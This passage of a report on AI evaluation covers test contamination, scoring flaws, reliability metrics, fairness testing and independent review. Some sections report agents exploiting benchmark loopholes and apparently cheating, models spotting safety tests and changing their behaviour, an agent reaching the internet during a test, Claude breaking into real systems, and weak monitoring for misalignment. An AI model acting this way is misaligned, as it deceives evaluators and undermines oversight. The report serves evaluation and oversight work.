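The third approach compares a model's accuracy on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If accuracy is higher on the earlier items, the model may have seen them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answering forecasting questions were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate when the outcome was known before the cutoff, so that a model could recall it instead of predicting it. The ranking of models on all 208 questions correlated only moderately (0.53) with their ranking on 94 clean ones.

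Scores can fall after the cutoff for reasons other than contamination, and contamination doesn't always make them fall. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the pattern depended on how they turned the same source documents into questions. When they used a language model to rewrite problems from a programming benchmark that had shown a clear fall, the fall disappeared. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop on recent exams, which counts against memorisation as the main reason for the high scores but, given Zhang and colleagues' result, doesn't rule that out.

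### Passing without doing the task

A flawed scoring program can give credit to a system that has not done the task, as τ-bench did with an agent that returned empty responses. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.6 percentage points. If the new tests are fair, the old ones were accepting many faulty fixes. Those fixes could have been genuine attempts that failed, so the lower scores don't show that the agents were looking for loopholes.

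The score is wrong whether the agent made honest mistakes or exploited a loophole, but the difference helps predict what it will do next. Honest mistakes will continue at roughly the same rate, while an agent that looks for loopholes may find new ones in the user's own checks.

Evaluators reported several apparent cases of loophole-seeking in 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covers an audit by Datacurve, which labelled some of Claude's passes on existing benchmarks as cheating. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in finding faults in the others. In August, Chivers reported in Semafor that Kimi K3 had reached the open internet during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available there. A pass under those conditions could show skill at finding answers rather than at security.

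Some agents also seem to know rules that only the hidden tests contain. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An AI judge did the counting, and a model can guess some rules from general knowledge, such as the ranges of the four voices in a Bach-style chorale, which music textbooks also give. The paper describes stronger evidence from an earlier audit, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it.

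### Recognising a test

A system that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. This is mainly a problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a system follows safety rules, because it may follow them only during the test. It can also distort tests of ability if the system takes more care with questions that look like exam questions.

In June 2026 The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported results from Neo Research, an evaluation lab in Singapore. Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, and GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. These scenarios are dramatic and perhaps easy to spot, so the rates may not apply to ordinary benchmarks. Still, a good result on this test isn't reliable evidence of how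 Kimi K2.6 normally behaves.

A model sometimes writes that it thinks it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should report such remarks alongside the results and discuss how they might affect validity. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

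### Remedies and the cost of secrecy

Keeping test items private prevents people from copying them across the web. But testers who send the items to a model through its developer's API also send them to the developer, and whether the items stay private then depends on what the developer does with its logs.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, as with FrontierCode's private tests, while openness contributed to SWE-bench Verified becoming "increasingly contaminated", as OpenAI describes it. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that an impartial third party hold secret test data, but they also want researchers to share their code and data so that others can check the work. A test can't fully satisfy both aims. Testers can publish a random sample of the items, let reviewers see the rest under supervision, and release each set once they stop using it. Outsiders can then correct old results, though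 too late to help anyone who has already bought the system.

New items avoid the problem for a while. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, which limits contamination. Yet DeepSWE scores fell on altered tasks in November of the same year the benchmark came out. Replacing the items also makes scores from different years hard to compare, unless testers run some old and new items side by side.

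Reading transcripts can reveal loopholes that leave visible traces. For large tests, the Network suggests using language models to scan transcripts for cheating, after checking the scanners against human labels. Transcripts are less useful for detecting contamination, since a memorised answer can look the same as one the model worked out.

Blind testing keeps the test data from developers. In July 2026 NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which some organisations supply unpublished datasets and others submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material.

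AITE should prevent most contamination, but it is still very small. It launched with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events, and with results from a single model. NIST says not to expect scores on these tasks to carry over to new ones. Outsiders will have to trust NIST and the data providers to find errors in the answer keys. Developers can also choose which models to submit, which makes selective reporting possible.

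### What the record should say about each problem

For predictive models, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. To complete it, a team has to argue that it kept training and test data separate, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the team makes claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have caught every type of leakage they had found. But a team can fill in the sheet wrongly, and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

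The city's record for its benefits assistant could be much shorter:

| Problem | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Leakage | "The supplier adjusted the assistant using 3,000 messages from our archive. We removed everyone who wrote those messages from the test." |
| Contamination | "We have not published the questions. We could not search the developer's training data. Accuracy on 60 newly written questions was 3 percentage points lower (95% interval: 12 points lower to 6 points higher)." |
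| Scoring flaws | "An assistant that gave the same reply to every question scored 4%. Two caseworkers read 50 passing answers and found 3 that were wrong." |
| Test recognition | "Not checked." |

The record should distinguish between "not checked", "could not check" and "checked and found nothing". Testers who found nothing should state their method and how large an effect it could have missed. For instance, the interval for the 60 new questions is so wide that it is consistent with serious contamination. Where the city could not check, the developer often can, so a buyer should ask the developer for the results of an overlap search.

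## What must be recorded about trustworthiness beyond accuracy?

Suppose the hospital's message sorter has earned its score fairly, on representative messages with a correct answer key. The hospital still doesn't know whether the sorter leaks patients' details or whether an outsider could tamper with it. The AI RMF names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and accuracy belongs to only the first:

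| Characteristic | A question about the message sorter |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does it find urgent messages, and does it do so every day? |
| Safe | What is the worst that could happen to a patient if it fails? |
| Secure and resilient | Can someone get a message marked urgent by adding hidden text? |
| Accountable and transparent | Do patients know that software sorts their messages, and who answers for mistakes? |
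| Explainable and interpretable | Can a nurse find out why it marked a message routine? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does the supplier keep copies of the messages? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it miss more urgent messages from older patients? |

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthiness, as Princeton University points out in its comments on the benchmark guidance. Following an international vocabulary standard, NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This order makes sense because findings about the other characteristics depend on a valid test and reasonably steady behaviour. If the sorter labels the same message differently from day to day, a test that finds no gap between age groups on Monday may find one on Tuesday. A clear explanation of a wrong label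 could do harm by persuading the nurse to accept it. Validity and reliability don't guarantee privacy, however, since a sorter with both could still leak every message it reads.

Few organisations will measure all seven. The hospital should list the ones it left out and give the reason for each, because readers may otherwise assume the system passed. If the hospital writes "We did not test security because the supplier forbids attacks on its servers", the next buyer knows to ask the supplier for its own results. If it left out explanations because it ran out of time, readers know that the hospital could still test them itself.

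### Four dimensions of reliability

Most benchmark evaluations measure only accuracy. The study behind Princeton's comments, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. It measures them with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
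|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Run every task five times. |
| Robustness | Coping with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then compare its confidence with the result. |
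| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have an AI judge search the transcripts for broken rules and rate how serious they are. |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use its confidence to decide which labels to check. The Brier score reflects both. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

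Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark.

### Two agents that score 70%

Outcome consistency is the metric that adds most to an accuracy figure. Imagine one agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, and another that has a 70% chance on every task, independently on each run. Over five runs per task, they would compare as follows:

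| | Always the same 70% | A 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 70% | 17% |

The 17% is 0.7⁵. A programmer who can test each attempt would prefer the second agent, but the hospital would prefer the first because it can plan for that agent's failures.

For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because every *p* is either 0 or 1. The second has a true score of 0.4² = 0.16, but its measured score approaches that only when testers run each task many times. With five runs per task, its observed success rates vary around 70%, which raises the expected score to about 0.33. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0. Testers should therefore report the number of runs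 per task with any consistency score, and compare only scores based on the same number of runs.

### Did reliability keep up with accuracy?

Princeton's March comments drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The published version of the study covers 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

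Newer models are noticeably better calibrated, and the most capable model from each company breaks the fewest rules. But outcome consistency is still low, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones on it. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Overall reliability has risen moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Developers have since released stronger models, so a buyer should repeat the tests instead of relying on these scores.

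The size of the lag depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Two ninths of the score comes from how well models handle faults and changed formats, where most were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve. The Brier score, which makes up a third, narrows the lag because it tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.79 if that rate is 70% and 0.95 if it is 95%, although its confidence doesn't help identify mistakes in either case. The results for individual metrics are therefore more informative than the trend in the overall score. However, they come from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and 26 airline tasks are too few to separate models that perform similarly.

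Reliability needs separate tests as long as models still fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but no model in their study is close to that on realistic tasks. At 70% accuracy, the two agents above are very different products. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be much use.

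For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more dimensions: recoverability (roughly, whether people can undo the system's mistakes) and governability (roughly, whether they can keep control of it). An agent that deletes a patient's file on one run in a thousand may do well on all the other measures, so the hospital would also want to know whether it can restore the file.

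### How a faulty answer key distorts confidence

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as ambiguous instructions and wrong answers in the key. Such errors lower accuracy scores, but they can mislead readers even more about calibration.

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the answer key wrongly marks ten of those 90 correct answers as incorrect, measured accuracy falls to 80%, and the agent appears overconfident by 10 percentage points. A second agent also gets 90 right but states only 80% confidence on each task. It is underconfident, but the same faulty key makes it look perfectly calibrated. A buyer who used these results to pick the better-calibrated agent would choose the wrong one.

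When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, calibration reliably improved but consistency did not. This is unsurprising because a faulty answer key can reject the same correct answer on all five runs, making the agent look consistently wrong.

### Fairness needs its own tests

An agent that steered Black home buyers away from certain neighbourhoods on every run would get a perfect score for outcome consistency. It could also be robust and well calibrated. Reliability tests therefore can't replace tests for discrimination. In March 2026 NFHA and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations asked NIST to explicitly include discrimination testing in its benchmark guidance.

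They want evaluators in high-stakes fields to look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means different outputs for identical inputs from people in different legally protected groups. The city could check its benefits assistant for this by sending the same question under different names and comparing the answers. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes between groups, which can happen even if the system treats everyone alike. For example, the assistant might tell every resident to use an online form that exists only in English. Changing the names would not reveal that problem, so the city would need to know what happened to the residents afterwards.

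The coalition also asks for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending, employment and health care, including results for each protected group, written procedures for human oversight and mandatory monitoring after deployment. It wants NIST to treat discriminatory output as a kind of worst-case behaviour, and to recommend what an organisation should do if an evaluation finds harm. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so adopting these requests would not oblige anyone to run the tests, but it would be harder to present an evaluation as complete if it left out discrimination.

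Existing benchmarks may not help much because, according to the coalition, their makers did not design them to detect the discrimination that AI systems can produce in regulated fields. A system can score well because a benchmark leaves out the relevant cases, so a record that cites such a score under "fairness" should list the forms of discrimination the benchmark could have detected.

### NIST's pilot with people

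All the tests described so far examine a system without its users. NIST's ARIA programme includes them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the first pilot, ARIA 0.1. The applications were chatbots for three everyday tasks that stood in for more serious ones. A TV guide had to avoid revealing plots, which stood in for protecting private information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

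NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used scripted prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe from someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, 19 people used them as they might at home. Trained annotators then assessed the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

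The pilot combined all of this in measurement trees, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define mathematically. The leaves of a tree are individual answers and annotations. Each point above them summarises the points below by a stated rule, such as the mean, until one number remains at the top. Here the numbers run from 0 to 10, higher numbers mean more risk to validity and reliability, and the top number is the worst of the three kinds of test:

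| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The travel planner appeared almost risk-free with scripted prompts but noticeably riskier when people used it. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Annotators gave its scripted conversations a risk score of 9 out of 10 for basic functionality, while field testers' own ratings averaged about 2. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users overlooked faults the annotators noticed, that the application handled scripted prompts badly, or that the script was unlike real meal planning. The high score also came from a small sample. The tree shows where the results disagree, but another test would be needed to find out why.

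The pilot can't show which application is best. NIST (2025) warns against comparing the columns, since each represents a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no error bars. NIST waited until after the testing to decide which questionnaire and annotation items represented validity, although it says later evaluations could decide this at the design stage. The trees cover just one characteristic, while the full index has ten dimensions, including all seven AI RMF characteristics, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*.

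NIST told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that ARIA is a research programme and is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification, so a supplier should not present participation as an endorsement. Organisations that want to run a similar evaluation themselves can use the planning manual NIST published in September 2026.

### Should all of this become one score?

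Any rule for combining characteristics includes a judgement about what matters. ARIA's rule of taking the worst result is cautious. If NIST had taken the median of the three kinds of test instead, the meal planner's overall score would have dropped from 6.30 to 3.39, below the TV guide's 3.55. Nobody should rank these two applications against each other, but the same reversal could happen with two sorters that a hospital tested this way. A manager who saw only the final numbers wouldn't know that the order depended on the rule.

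Greenberg and colleagues reply that a tree makes the judgement visible. Readers can see each rule, disagree with it and recalculate the score. They can also compare two systems without relying only on the headline number, by ranking one above the other only if it does at least as well at every point of the tree. This is a good answer for readers who have the whole tree, but it is less useful to the manager, because the headline number is usually reported without the tree, and when a tree has dozens of points, neither system is likely to match or beat the other at all of them.

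Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. They multiply the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent with severe violations on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with minor violations on 4%, although the hospital would not regard the two as equal.

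A better approach is to set a minimum, before testing, for each characteristic the organisation is unwilling to trade away. The hospital might reject any sorter that leaks a patient's details, however few urgent messages it misses. It can then combine the remaining results if it needs to, provided it publishes the individual results and the rule for combining them, and lists each severe failure separately.

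### Designing an assessment around the decision

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework leaves the choice of characteristics and tests to the organisation. NIST describes an assessment as a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the city's benefits assistant, they might work like this:

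1. *Articulate and organize.* The city wants to decide whether residents can use the assistant without a caseworker. It needs to know about wrong answers, leaks of personal details and differences between languages.
2. *Define and construct.* It defines a serious error as one that could cost a resident a benefit. Its Events are a scripted test, a day of attempts to extract other people's details and a month's trial with 200 residents. Its Tools include an answer key and a questionnaire.
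3. *Apply and measure.* The assistant does well on the scripted test and leaks nothing. In the trial, though, a fifth of the residents misunderstand its advice about deadlines.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* The city asks why the results differ. It concludes that the answers are correct but hard to follow, and keeps caseworkers involved for questions about deadlines.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. In Marks's experience, organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The draft warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being good once people treat it as a target.

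However, this flexibility means that a city that didn't want to find leaks could leave privacy out of its objectives and still follow all four stages. The omission would be harder to hide if the city compared its objectives with the seven characteristics in the AI RMF and explained each one it left out. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

### When to reopen the record

Since reliability means performing as required for a given time and under given conditions, a claim about it should give an end date and list those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because databases move, data formats change and people revise the documents an agent relies on. Security findings are even less likely to remain valid. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says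 the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

The hospital could agree on its triggers before it starts using the sorter:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, even under the same name. | All the main results, including consistency |
| New clinic software changes the format of messages. | Robustness, and the share of urgent messages missed |
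| The sorter starts replying to patients without a nurse's approval. | Safety, consistency and privacy, against stricter minimums |
| Someone publishes a new way to attack such systems. | Security |
| The sorter contributes to a patient's harm, or nearly does. | Similar cases, and the definition of "urgent" |
| Six months pass without any of these. | A sample of old and new messages |

Repeating some old messages helps the hospital distinguish a change in the sorter from a change in what patients write. The sample has to be large enough to detect a drop that matters, which for rare urgent messages may mean combining several months of data.

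Changes in how people use the system are the hardest to notice. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required level of reliability should rise with a system's autonomy, and the sorter's autonomy can grow without any change to the software. In the first month, nurses might read every message marked "routine" by the end of the day, but a year later only one in ten, because the labels are usually right. The sorter would still miss the same share of urgent messages, but the patients who sent them would wait longer for anyone to notice. The hospital should track how many routine messages nurses open and how soon, and reopen the record if either figure differs greatly from its value during the test.

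## How can readers tell that results were not shaped by the tester's interests?

The company that sells the hospital its message sorter earns more if the sorter scores well, and the same company may run the tests. The score may still be accurate, but testers decide which version to submit, when to stop tuning and which results to publish. A tester who hopes for a high score can make each decision in good faith and still mislead readers. So readers need to know who paid for the test, in addition to seeing the plan, the bad runs and enough detail to check the work.

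### What counts as scientific integrity

The narrowest definitions of research misconduct cover only fraud. US federal policy, for example, defines it as fabrication (inventing results), falsification (distorting them) and plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Falsification includes leaving out results in a way that makes the record misrepresent the research, so hiding test runs with bad results can qualify.

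A 2023 framework from the US National Science and Technology Council defines scientific integrity more broadly, as adherence to professional practices, ethical behaviour, honesty and objectivity when conducting, managing, using or communicating science. It also stresses inclusivity, transparency and protection from inappropriate influence.

The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of 23 May 2025, told agencies to reconsider the policies they had adopted under the previous administration. Its nine tenets are that science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings, designed so that hypotheses can fail, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. The US Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* divides the first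 tenet into reproducibility and replicability. In AI testing, reproducing a score roughly means recalculating it from saved answers, while replicating it means running the test again.

The tenets are more specific about method than the 2023 definition, and most would suit a TEVV record. The order binds federal agencies and, where practicable, their contractors, so it doesn't cover a private developer testing its own product. But NIST has adopted the order's phrase and says good evaluation practices "advance gold-standard science".

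Most of the criticism concerns enforcement. In each agency, a senior appointee, usually chosen by the president, oversees the process for judging alleged violations and correcting scientific information. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to. In a 2025 open letter organised by the US campaign group Stand Up for Science, thousands of researchers argued that the order uses the language of open science to let political appointees overrule or punish research they dislike. The order does exclude differences of opinion from misconduct and requires agencies to protect staff who consider alternative scientific opinions, but a rule against conflicts of interest is weak if the person applying it has one. AI companies face a similar problem when the managers who approve a product launch also decide which test results to publish.

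Fair-minded testers with no stake in the result can also do poor work. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that AI researchers usually equate rigour with sound method and neglect five other aspects of it:

- *Epistemic rigour* concerns the background assumptions. Some researchers have tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and no statistical method can rescue the assumption that character shows in a face.
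- *Normative rigour* concerns the values and conventions behind the work, such as a preference for speed over caution.
- *Conceptual rigour* concerns the definition of constructs, such as "urgent".
- *Reporting rigour* concerns which findings the testers present, and how.
- *Interpretative rigour* concerns what they conclude from the findings.

A supplier's interests can affect any of these. For example, a supplier with a fast sorter might persuade the hospital to make response time the main measure, then measure it perfectly. Olteanu and colleagues want researchers to state and justify their values and assumptions so that others can object, but they don't prescribe particular ones.

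### The best of several equal versions

Selective reporting can raise a score even if every number is accurate, just as picking the best of 20 equally good prompts can. Suppose a supplier has several versions of the city's benefits assistant, and each would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 250 questions and reports only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The best of *k* scores will be, on average,

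80% + *cₖ* × 2.5 points,

where *cₖ* is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal curve.

| Versions tested | *cₖ* | Average reported score | Chance that the reported 95% interval lies entirely above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.9% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 84.7% | 40% |

A reader can't correct the winning score without knowing how many versions the supplier tried. If the supplier uses the same 250 questions for every version, the inflation is smaller, because an easy set of questions helps all of them equally. With a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' scores, the best score of ten would average about 82.8%. Testing the winner once more on new questions removes the inflation, and its new score will average 80%.

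### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a large public leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The study covered about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart, so a provider could raise its score by submitting the same model twice and publishing the better result.

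The study also found unequal access to the site's data. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers trained a model with increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that any provider could test privately, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it isn't unfair for one provider to submit more models than another. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. LMArena declined to publish scores for unreleased models because the public couldn't test them, but it accepted a suggestion to change how it chooses which models to show.

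LMArena makes a good case that luck has little effect. With 3,000 votes per version, a rating's standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would lead by only about 13 points by chance, enough to win 52% of votes. New votes after release would shrink even that lead.

Fresh votes don't prevent a misleading ranking if a company enters a model designed to please voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd. The first rating may have been accurate for the experimental model, but it misled anyone who assumed it applied to the public version. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their analysis, but their interest doesn't explain Meta's two rankings.

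### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, whereas earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then, in an updated version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, acknowledged that the organisation should have been more transparent. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

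Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. A company can have good reasons to pay for a benchmark, since expert mathematicians are expensive and few others will fund their work. But outsiders couldn't check the verbal agreement, and a developer with access to the problems can benefit without training on them. For example, it could use them to choose between versions of a model, which would produce the inflation calculated above.

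The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had tested on a different set of problems and might have used more computing power or a better scaffold. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is therefore weak evidence of misuse, but it shows why a buyer should want an independent score for the product on sale.

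### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated plan before they have any results, and the best evidence that this helps comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other things may have changed too, such as the quality of existing treatments, but it's hard to believe that new treatments suddenly became so much less effective.

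A plan helps only if someone compares it with the results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had problems in how they reported outcomes, such as leaving out planned measures or adding new ones without saying so.

Preregistration is also easier to evade in AI testing than in medicine. A medical trial takes years and needs patients, so researchers can't easily run one secretly before registering it. A developer can run a benchmark overnight and file its plan after seeing the results. A plan is therefore more convincing if an outsider withholds the test questions until the developer has filed the plan.

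Keeping separate questions for the final score has a similar weakness, because a team that checks ten versions against them and keeps the best has in effect used them for tuning. An outsider can help here too, by running the final test and counting the attempts.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can check an argument as well as a score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developers didn't intend, was unlikely as of July. It supports this with eight numbered claims, including that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

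METR, the nonprofit whose studies of programmers appeared earlier, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

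METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the conclusion less useful for future models, which will be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed about the level of risk but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the assessment would probably have produced it anyway. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an assessment would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it's high, a result of "low" multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and the reader ends up only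 83% sure. If it would report "low" just 5% of the time when the risk is high, the same result would make the reader almost 99% sure.

Anthropic acknowledges that its methods could miss something. Its models may be better at hiding abilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in one of the main safeguards, even if every sentence in it was true.

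In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but its own tests and other later evidence supported the conclusion.

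An outside check can also help before the evaluator starts work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

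### How independent is an outside evaluator?

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

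The published reviews are some evidence against this view, since an evaluator eager to please its host would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate. But Anthropic can veto publication, which brings back the selection problem. When METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing, readers learn that this review is intact, but they can't tell whether a harsher one went unpublished. An evaluator could reduce that doubt by announcing each review before starting it, with the terms of access and a publication date, so that readers would notice if the review never appeared.

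Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the comparison with a bank supervisor. METR has similar access but, unlike a supervisor, can't compel Anthropic to act on what it finds.

### When is it reasonable to withhold evidence?

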